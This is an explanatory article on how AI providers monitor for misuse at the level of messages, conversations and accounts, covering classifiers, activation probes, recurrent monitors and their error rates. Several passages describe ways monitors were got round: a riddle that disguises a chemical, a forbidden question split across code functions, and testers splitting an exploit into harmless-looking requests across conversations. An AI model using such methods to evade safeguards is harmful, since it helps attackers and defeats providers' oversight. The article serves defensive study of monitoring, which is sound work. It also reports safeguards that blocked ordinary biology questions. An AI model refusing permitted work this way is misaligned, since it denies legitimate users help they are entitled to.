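# Detecting AI misuse from single messages, whole conversations or account histories

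## What a misuse monitor looks at and how its errors are counted

A misuse monitor runs alongside an AI model and looks for signs that someone is using the model to do harm, such as writing malicious software or running a fraud. The company that offers the model, called the provider, also trains it to refuse such requests. That training sometimes fails, and the monitor is meant to catch some of the requests that get through.

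Most monitors are AI models too. Some are small classifiers that quickly score a text. Others are full language models that check the text against a written policy and reason about it before answering. After a high score, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, can add instructions that steer the model's reply, stop the reply, warn the account's owner or close the account (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). Stopping a reply requires a judgement within moments, but closing an account can wait for a longer review of the owner's activity.

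### Four units of judgement

A monitor can judge as little as a single message, or one request together with its answer. OpenAI runs a system of this sort on all conversations with its GPT-6 Astra model. It describes two stages in the model's system card, the safety document released with the model in September 2026. A fast classifier checks whether a message touches on biological risks, chemical risks or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

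A session is one continuous conversation or agent run with a single context. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as email or a code runner and reading the results of its actions, so its sessions can be long. In an example from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), an agent first commits to something harmful at message 25 and completes the overall goal at message 68.

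An account history includes every session that the provider can link to one account or user identifier. Anthropic monitors some of this history by having a model summarise individual interactions, then checking the summaries for misuse across the account. Anthropic says this helps it find behaviour that breaks its rules only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. However, a business may serve thousands of people through one account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user to their traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the others.

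The widest unit of monitoring is related activity across several accounts. The provider looks for signs that different accounts belong to one person or group, often using outside evidence such as industry reports. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI warns that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole.

### What fixes a monitor's behaviour

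Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the part of the record that the monitor reads, and the cadence is the set of points at which it gives a judgement. The scoring function turns what the monitor has read into a number, which in their experiments is a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

How much a monitor reads and how often it gives a score are separate choices. A simple monitor reads only the agent's current message and scores each one as it arrives. Another reads the whole conversation so far and gives a new score after every message. A provider could also run a monitor once a night over an entire account history. That monitor might recognise a pattern that no message-level classifier could, but only after the replies had gone out.

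The monitor raises a flag when a score reaches a threshold that the provider sets. If σ<sub>t</sub> is the score at message t and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at the earliest judged message where σ<sub>t</sub> ≥ θ. Lowering θ catches more misuse but also flags more innocent activity.

### The fraudulent job applicants

One of the clearest real cases for looking beyond single messages involves job applications. In its case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025), OpenAI reported that it had banned dozens of accounts linked to people who appeared to be getting remote jobs under false identities. The activity resembled a scheme that Microsoft and Google had connected to North Korea, though OpenAI could not establish where the operators were.

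The operators used the accounts to produce material for each step of recruitment: résumés and cover letters fitted to particular vacancies, additional personas to act as references, and plausible answers to interview questions. After apparently getting hired, they used the models to write code and message their coworkers. Honest applicants and employees ask for most of these things every day, so a cover letter is evidence of fraud only when something else shows that the applicant does not exist.

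The operators also asked for cover stories to explain why a new employee avoided video calls, and that request alone might have made an attentive reader suspicious. Still, most of the requests would have looked ordinary when read one at a time.

OpenAI returned to the scheme in a second case study in June 2025, which distinguished two apparent types of operator. A core group tried to automate the writing of résumés and sought to recruit helpers. Likely contractors completed application tasks and wrote messages asking about their pay. So even the full history of one account might have held only one worker's share of the fraud. OpenAI also observed that using AI at every step had increased the operators' exposure, because it gave investigators insight into the whole workflow. Dividing up a task can hide its purpose from a message-level classifier but leave a long record for anyone who can connect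 the parts. OpenAI did not explain in either case study how it first found the accounts, so the case is better evidence that harm can be spread across messages and accounts than that any particular kind of monitor will find it.

This is called decomposed misuse, the pursuit of a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless. OpenAI did not use the term for the job applicants, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) interpret the case that way in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. In Pramod and colleagues' formal version, a user divides a goal h into requests q<sub>1</sub>, …, q<sub>k</sub> that together are enough to accomplish h, although no single request is.

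Their definition concerns what each request accomplishes, which can differ from how the request looks. In many of their test cases, the agent does something concretely harmful several requests before the one that puts the final goal within reach. A monitor can do well on these cases by spotting a single harmful step without connecting the requests, but real cases may not contain such a step.

Ordinary-looking requests also appear in misuse that nobody has deliberately split into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity the company had found in a "gray zone" of requests such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. Context decides whether these are innocent. The subject of a message may not show whether it is misuse either. OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up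 to three times more often than to run them.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a service has 1,000 accounts, each with ten sessions of ten messages. Ten of the accounts belong to people misusing the service, and each of these has two harmful sessions with five harmful messages in each. A monitor scores every message separately and flags 120 of the 100,000. Twenty of the flags are correct, and the other 100 are false positives, all on innocent accounts. The provider can count these flags by message, session or account, treating a session or account as flagged if the monitor flagged any message in it.

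| Errors counted by | Harmful cases | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases | Harmless cases flagged | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 100 | 20 | 99,900 | 100 | 20% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Session | 20 | 12 | 9,980 | 95 | 60% | 11% | 1.0% |
| Account | 10 | 9 | 990 | 80 | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags, here 20 of 100 harmful messages, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are real misuse, here 20 of 120, or about 17%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags, here 100 of 99,900 messages, or about 0.1%. People easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate, and so can miss that five out of six of this monitor's message flags are mistakes.

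The reason is the base rate, which is the share of cases the monitor judges that are misuse. When harmful cases are rare, even a tiny fraction of the harmless ones can outnumber them. The base rate also depends on the unit being judged. In this example, misuse makes up 0.1% of messages, 0.2% of sessions and 1% of accounts.

The monitor is the same in every row. Its false-positive rate is 0.1% per message, but it flags 8% of innocent customers because each account gives it many chances to make a mistake. If each harmless message carries an independent probability p of a false flag, an innocent account with n messages gets at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 0.001, that is about 9.5% for 100 messages and 63% for 1,000. Real mistakes tend to cluster, since a toxicologist may set off the same alarm every week, and clustering lowers the number of people affected. Heavy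 users are still more likely to be falsely flagged. Recall also rises when errors are counted by account, because the monitor needs to flag only one message to catch someone who sends ten harmful ones.

Counting errors by account is different from judging by account. A provider could wait for several flags, or have a second monitor read the account's history, instead of judging a sender by one flagged message. Each policy would have its own error rates.

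Pramod and colleagues count errors by session, so a harmless session with one or more flags counts as one false positive. They report recall at a threshold that flags no more than 10% of harmless sessions. A large provider could hardly stop or review a tenth of its harmless traffic, so these figures are better for comparing monitors than for predicting how well one would work in deployment. The main part of their test of decomposed misuse contains 582 harmful sessions and 583 harmless ones. Precision measured on such an evenly split sample would be almost useless for estimating precision on real traffic, so they avoid measures that change with the share of harmful cases.

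Another common measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. The measure is convenient because it does not depend on the base rate, but a high AUC on one kind of case is little evidence of a high AUC on another. One of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested reads the whole conversation and judges the intent behind it. It reached 0.96 on decomposed misuse but only 0.52 on sessions where an outsider had planted instructions in material the agent was reading. On those sessions, no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%.

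### Which cases count as innocent

Even with the unit settled, a false-positive rate depends on whose innocent messages are used to measure it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second collection, LMSYS-Chat, filtered in the same way. Getting back to 1% required stricter thresholds, which made the monitors miss more. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard went from missing 162 of 344 test requests to missing 270. A provider that sets thresholds using one group of customers can therefore expect a different error rate on another.

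It is also unclear how to score a flag on a harmful request that the model refuses. Pramod and colleagues built copies of their harmful sessions in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step, and they counted any flag on these copies as a false positive because no harm followed. Monitors designed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies with most of the underlying models tested. This scoring is fair for a monitor meant to interrupt harmful work, but it seems less fair for one that judges account histories, because a string of refused requests may be the sort of evidence it is meant to collect.

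### How far to look, and on what terms

Both large companies now hold that some misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, but they have drawn different conclusions about what to store. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule, in force since June 2026, that the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule also applies to business customers who had been using zero data retention, where the provider keeps no content once it has answered. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient, because sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts. It also acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept. Its compromise moves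 the stored record into cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer's own staff.

OpenAI kept its promise not to retain such data. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it acknowledged that its existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately and previewed a replacement called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the new system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal.

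*Magnet* (2026) goes further than either company has described, arguing that defenders should track what a user has progressively enabled the system to produce over many sessions, instead of searching each session for bad intent. But a monitor is a surveillance mechanism, as Pramod and colleagues acknowledge about the monitors they study. OpenAI has expanded the context its monitors use for higher-risk users, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it warned that its safeguards may sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

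People disagree about whether a provider should look beyond the current message to earlier messages in the session, the account's history, or other accounts that seem related. They disagree equally about the terms, including how long records are kept, who holds them, and how much suspicion a provider should need before linking a user's requests from last month to their current ones.

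## The case for judging each message as it arrives

A monitor that scores a reply while the model is still writing it can prevent harm that a later review could only respond to. If a user gets the model to start explaining how to purify a nerve agent, the provider can withhold the rest of the explanation. A review of the account the following week might end in a ban, but the user would still have the instructions.

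Judging messages as they arrive also benefits users. A flag on one message points to particular words, so the provider can say which exchange caused the block and which rule it broke. An appeal reviewer has to read only that exchange. An accusation that three months of activity resembles fraud is much harder to explain or to answer. Because the judgement does not depend on the user's earlier activity, the provider can in principle discard the text as soon as the reply is sent.

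### From a written policy to a threshold

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe an early classifier of this kind, built at Meta. They began with a written policy describing six categories of harm, such as criminal planning and illegal weapons. They then took the opening messages from an existing collection of conversations and had a language model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and chose a category. The researchers trained a small language model to reproduce these labels, using part of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs.

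Llama Guard receives a policy, a conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the model. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer counts as criminal planning. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category. The provider compares its score, which is the probability it gives to "unsafe", with a threshold. A company can substitute its own policy because the policy is part of the input. To teach the classifier to follow whatever policy it received, the researchers deleted the violated category from the policy in some training examples and changed the label to safe.

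*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, focuses much more narrowly on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main concern is universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. A novice trying to build a weapon would need many detailed answers and could not check them, so a technique that works only once would be much less useful.

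Their written policy, or constitution, lists permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each topic. The researchers multiplied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also had another model invent new attacks, some spread over several turns. They added a pool of harmless examples from contractors, with no customer traffic in it.

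From this material they trained two classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the reply so far after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the reply stops. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so the classifier has to recognise harm early.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the system, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable, and the attackers exposed a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier raised a flag. A later version stopped over 95% of a set of automated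 jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. In one example, a user sets a riddle in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid, and the model answers in the same language. To an output classifier that cannot see the riddle, the answer looks like whimsical advice about the sun's fire and the sea's gift. Another attack splits a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asks the model to reassemble and answer it.

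Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that broke up requests and obscured the answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But because the drop varied between attacks, an attacker who keeps trying may find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and then scores the reply as it is generated, in the context of the conversation. It worked better against attackers than the two separate classifiers but used 50% more computation. They reduced this by adding a lightweight classifier that screens exchanges first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone, so that stage can be oversensitive.

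The first stage of the final system is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as the model runs. The model has already computed these activations, so scoring them takes almost no extra computation. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion.

The probe is difficult to train because the labels cover whole exchanges. Suppose two replies share the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful. The opening is then labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, and ordinary training would push its score towards 50%. The researchers first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from causing a flag. They then weight each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄<sub>t</sub>), where z̄<sub>t</sub> is the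 average at token t. Nearly all the correction falls on passages that the probe already scores as suspicious, so it can go on scoring the opening as harmless.

When a score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 z<sub>classifier</sub>

The probe's output still counts toward the final decision because the probe and the second classifier make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the two together missed fewer attacks than either did alone.

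Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
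| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal figure comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic beginning in December 2025, which the system scored without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused one query in 2,000, or 0.05%. The researchers compare this with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but most of that improvement came before the new design, since their previous system refused only 0.073%.

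A refusal rate also differs from a false-positive rate, since some of the refused queries may have been real misuse. An average over all traffic probably understates the burden on scientists. When the probe and the separate classifiers were set to refuse the same share of ordinary chat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The same number of queries would have found one or two vulnerabilities at the exchange classifier's rate and three or four at the previous generation's rate, so one discovery is too few to rank the designs with confidence. The final system may also still have a universal jailbreak. No one in the bounty programme for the version with two exchange classifiers found one,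 but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Message classifiers that read the conversation

"Message-level" is now a loose description, because these detectors can also use earlier turns. The exchange classifier judges a reply in the context of the preceding conversation. The probe has access to earlier turns too, because a language model computes its activations from everything in its context. Even Llama Guard accepted conversations of several turns, although Inan and colleagues built its training set from opening messages. Newer probes can carry information forward more directly. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, for example, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent probe that updates a running state at each token.

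The dispute is therefore over how much context a monitor should use and what it should keep when a session ends. These classifiers can consider the third message when they judge the thirtieth, but they start from nothing when the user opens a new conversation. Access to earlier text also does not guarantee that a classifier uses it well. Cunningham and colleagues cut off the recorded jailbreaks in their tests at 20,000 tokens, and an agent's session on a large program can be much longer.

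Reading more context also makes decisions harder to explain, which weakens one of the original arguments for judging single messages. With the acid riddle, neither the question nor the answer is offending by itself, so an explanation has to connect the two. Llama Guard at least names a category that a user could dispute, whereas a probe produces only a score. The probe can show where in the reply the score rose, but a provider that wants to give a reason has to find it another way.

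### Classifiers for biology and hacking

The real-time safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models follow the same design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable is open to everyone and has strict classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is limited to vetted users and has looser ones. For cyber misuse, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that seems related to cybersecurity. The system then combines the probe's verdict with that of a trained language model to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long agent tasks, where it sees the greatest potential for widespread abuse.

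OpenAI's system for GPT-6 Astra also has a fast first stage and a slower second one. Cunningham and colleagues contrasted their own first stage, which looked for jailbreaks, with OpenAI's earlier filters, which looked first for a dangerous topic. Anthropic's cyber probe seems closer to a topic filter, so the two companies' designs may be converging. OpenAI also relies on Astra itself to take context into account. It reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader situation and the user has made no explicit request.

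On most interfaces, a request that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so a blocked user may still get an answer. This makes each false positive less harmful, though someone paying for the better model still loses out. When Fable 5 came out, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while continuing to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards had blocked a great deal of ordinary science.

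A provider can also repair a classifier without retraining the model it guards. One jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when the models returned in July, a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

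A drawback of immediate blocking is that attackers learn which attempts failed. Anthropic tests for this with an automated attacker that gets up to 400 calls to the protected model, is told when the classifiers have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 in this test. Persistent human attackers have sometimes succeeded. SC Media reported in June 2026 that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, had exploited a Firefox vulnerability with Opus 4.8 running behind Fable's safeguards. The work took five days of repeated attempts and required custom software.

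These users are still subject to data retention despite real-time classification, since Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to the models with its strictest classifiers. Developers also need some real traffic to measure a classifier's errors. To estimate how often Fable 5.1 would block legitimate security work, for example, Anthropic sampled past requests and had a language model sort them.

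### When a step carries no signal

The central objection to message-level classification is decomposed misuse. Suppose that, for one step of a plan, malicious and innocent users send exactly the same range of requests. Then for any scoring function s and any threshold θ,

P(s(q) ≥ θ | malicious) = P(s(q) ≥ θ | innocent)

Here q is the request. The classifier's recall on that step equals its false-positive rate, and its AUC is 0.5. Better training cannot help, because the text does not contain the information that separates the two groups.

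Defenders of message-level classification can accept this and reply that a plan may still contain a few essential steps. If building a weapon always requires some rare and dangerous piece of help, the provider can refuse that help to everyone and allow the harmless steps, without having to judge anyone's intentions. Anthropic applies this reasoning to its "prohibited" category of cyber requests, such as building ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. OpenAI likewise requires its safeguards for Astra to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

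Trajectory Labs' attack on Fable 5.1, which lasted about 74 hours, was a fairly direct test of this reply. The lab's testers tried to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten of the apparent successes, the testers had instead split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as requests for fixes, tests for the fixes and explanations of a type of flaw. In these cases, they never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal.

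Six of those ten attempts produced no working exploit. The other four succeeded only with help from a less capable second model. In three, the second model assembled the exploit from Fable's harmless-looking material. In the fourth, which used the well-known Log4Shell flaw from 2021, Fable wrote several components in separate new conversations and ran the script that combined them. The second model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

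Fable's classifiers withheld the critical steps, and the testers never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. But refusing a step is much less useful if the attacker can get it elsewhere. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. If so, splitting the requests gained the attackers little. The system card doesn't include that comparison, though, and the answer could change as freely available models improve. The Log4Shell attempt also shows why the end of a session matters, since a classifier with no memory across conversations could not connect the components while the testers were requesting them.

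Refusing critical steps to everyone denies help to innocent people who need it. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have harmless reasons to examine compiled programs. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations with legitimate work in security or biomedical research can apply to be vetted for access to the less restricted Mythos models. Vetting does use information about the account, but the provider collects it openly and in advance instead of inferring it from past requests.

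The reply works best where the dangerous knowledge is scarce and the critical steps are easy to name, as with some weapons and exploits. It works poorly for the fraudulent job applicants, because a provider that refused to write résumés would turn away far more honest applicants than fraudulent ones.

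## The case for judging the whole conversation

When no single request is worth refusing, a monitor needs evidence from other requests, and the nearest ones are earlier in the same conversation. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the precursors of an explosive, then reaction conditions, and later purification. A chemistry student might ask any of these questions, but a user who gets detailed answers to all of them may have something close to a set of instructions.

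Shen and colleagues define the point at which such a conversation becomes dangerous. Let x<sub>t</sub> be everything up to turn t (a turn is one question and its answer), including the answer the model is about to give. Let Suff(x<sub>t</sub>, g) equal 1 if this material is enough for a capable person to achieve a harmful goal g, and 0 if it is not. The critical turn is

t* = min {t : Suff(x<sub>t</sub>, g) = 1}

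An ideal monitor would block the answer at the critical turn, t*, and let every earlier answer through. Which turn is critical depends on the model's answers as well as the user's questions. If the model gives only general guidance, the same questions may never add up to anything dangerous.

A session is also the largest unit that a provider can judge without joining separate records. Applications commonly send the conversation so far with each new request, because the model needs it to reply. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that even a simple filter between the application and the model therefore has access to the full conversation. The provider can judge it and then discard it, without knowing who the user is or what they asked last month.

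There is some direct evidence that conversation history helps detect misuse. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined models' internal activations during attacks such as Crescendo, which begins with innocent questions and escalates in small steps. Activations from the full conversation distinguished harmful conversations best. Removing the history and compressing the exchange into one message generally lowered the AUC.

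*PsychoPass* (2026) instead removed the latest turns from six-turn conversations. Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's classifier, caught 24% of the harmful conversations when it had all six turns and 16% when it had five. Its AUC fell from 0.58 to 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. This is weaker evidence for keeping earlier turns, because attackers often make their real request at the end. A classifier that read only the latest message might improve just as much when the final turn was included.

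### Turning many scores into one

The simplest way to judge a conversation is to score every message separately and take the maximum, so one blatant request can flag the whole conversation. But the maximum doesn't reflect persistence, and each extra message is another chance for a false alarm. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) used 2,400 conversations to compare this rule with giving the same detectors the whole conversation at once. Google's ShieldGemma missed 78% of harmful conversations and flagged 20% of harmless ones when it scored messages separately, compared with 84% and 10% when it was given the whole conversation.

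Averaging the scores makes one odd message matter less. Its weakness is that an average can never exceed the highest score that goes into it. For scores s<sub>i</sub> and positive weights w<sub>i</sub>,

Σw<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> / Σw<sub>i</sub> ≤ max s<sub>i</sub>

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and each of a user's 20 messages scores 0.5. The average and the maximum are both 0.5, so neither rule will flag this user, however long the attempts continue.

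Corll proposes adding a bonus for persistence to the highest score. The core of the formula is

score = max s<sub>i</sub> + 0.45 × (share of messages with s<sub>i</sub> > 0)

The method also raises the session score when a user escalates, repeats nearly the same request or mixes several kinds of suspicious phrase. Four messages that each score 0.5 now produce a session score of 0.95, while one such message among three innocent ones produces 0.61. In Corll's test, the method caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. But Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from known jailbreak phrases of the kinds that the scoring is designed to detect. Adding up scores cannot help if every message scores zero, and the method caught nothing in two other collections where the attackers used innocuous language.

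Probes have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they score individual tokens. Averaging those scores over a long input can hide a short harmful passage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that letting a probe learn which tokens to weight most heavily instead caused too many false alarms on long inputs. One of their solutions averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The 16-token average that Cunningham and colleagues use also steadies the score.

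These short windows capture little of how a conversation has developed. The same is true of a running average that gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous average, because a score from ten tokens ago carries only about 0.05% of the weight.

A recurrent monitor can learn what to remember. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and revises the list as new text arrives. One common design, the gated recurrent unit, uses the update

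h<sub>t</sub> = (1 − z<sub>t</sub>) ⊙ h<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> ⊙ h̃<sub>t</sub>

Here h<sub>t−1</sub> is the old state, h̃<sub>t</sub> is a proposed new one, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate z<sub>t</sub> contains numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each entry to replace. Training can adjust the gate so that the state keeps traces of a question about precursors and gradually loses small talk. Because the state has a fixed size, each update takes the same amount of computation however long the conversation is. But the monitor cannot reread an early message when a later one gives it a new meaning. Like a probe's score, the state would also be of little use to someone appealing a block.

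A language model that reads the full transcript can return to earlier messages and describe how they connect to later ones. But rereading a growing transcript takes a lot of compute, and the model can miss the relevant messages in a long one. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four language-model monitors either the whole conversation or only its last five turns. Three did worse with the whole conversation, and the fourth did no better. Llama Guard 4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.51 with the last five turns and 0.42 with the whole conversation.

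DeepContext, a recurrent monitor from the company Highflame, updates its state once per turn. On 210 harmful and 800 harmless conversations, it reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the next best monitors. It caught 83% of the harmful conversations, and 86% of its flags were correct.

Albrethsen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that memory matters more than model size, but the comparison doesn't show that cleanly. The language-model monitors in the main comparison saw five turns, so the result does not compare whole conversations with single messages. DeepContext had also been trained on other examples from three of the collections used in the test. The harmful conversations were longer, with a median of seven turns against four, so a monitor with a running state could have used length as a clue.

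### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI published a much larger test of a recurrent monitor in November 2026. The company's Iris Cyber Probe monitors its Beam model for cyber misuse. At each token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one of Beam's layers and compresses them into 64 features. It uses these to update a state of 128 numbers, from which it calculates a harm score between 0 and 1. The state starts at zero in every new conversation.

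The probe has only about 350,000 adjustable parameters. Running it on an additional GPU reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, even though the probe scored each token before users received it.

Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations from deployment, outside vendors and an automated attacker. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, one for each distinct request, action or explanation. The labelling model then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using the conversation up to that point. If uncertain answers could lead to different verdicts, the chunk received no label. This produced just over a million labelled chunks.

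The test used 6,282 other sessions, 2,828 of which contained harmful chunks. Half the sessions were longer than about 19,000 tokens, and the longest had 221,000. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged about 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. Even one chunk over the threshold flagged a session, so Iris combines a recurrent state with the maximum rule.

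The table compares Iris with two other probes and with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model. The memoryless probe scores each token using only that token's activations. The weighted-average probe combines the tokens so far using learned weights. Kimi K3 scores each chunk after reading the preceding conversation.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
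|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Memoryless probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.27% |
| Weighted-average probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.02% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.85% |

Iris caught far more of the harmful chunks than Kimi K3, but it also flagged more of the harmless ones. Nearly all of these false flags were in sessions that contained misuse elsewhere. Iris flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those sessions and only 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless sessions. When the researchers inspected the false flags in harmful sessions, many of the chunks appeared harmful after all, so the labelling model had probably missed some misuse.

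The gap almost disappears when results are counted by session, because one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole session. Iris caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. A provider that only wants a list of sessions to review would gain little from Iris's memory at this threshold. Iris's advantage was larger when thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless validation sessions. It then caught 80.2% of harmful sessions, compared with 75.7% for the memoryless probe and 64.9% for Kimi K3.

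The results favour a recurrent state over a weighted average, since Iris caught more harmful chunks while flagging fewer harmless ones. They do not show how much a monitor gains by reading the whole conversation, because Kimi K3 had the earlier turns and the memoryless probe drew on them through Beam's activations. The comparison with Kimi K3 also gives Iris an advantage, because the same labelling process produced Iris's training labels and the test labels, while Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt at each chunk.

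Alfano and colleagues also tested the monitors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless isolated requests from CyberSecEval, a public cybersecurity test. When false alarms had to be rare, all three language models they tested separated harmful from harmless requests better than Iris did. Iris's lead therefore seems specific to long agent sessions, which it was also trained on.

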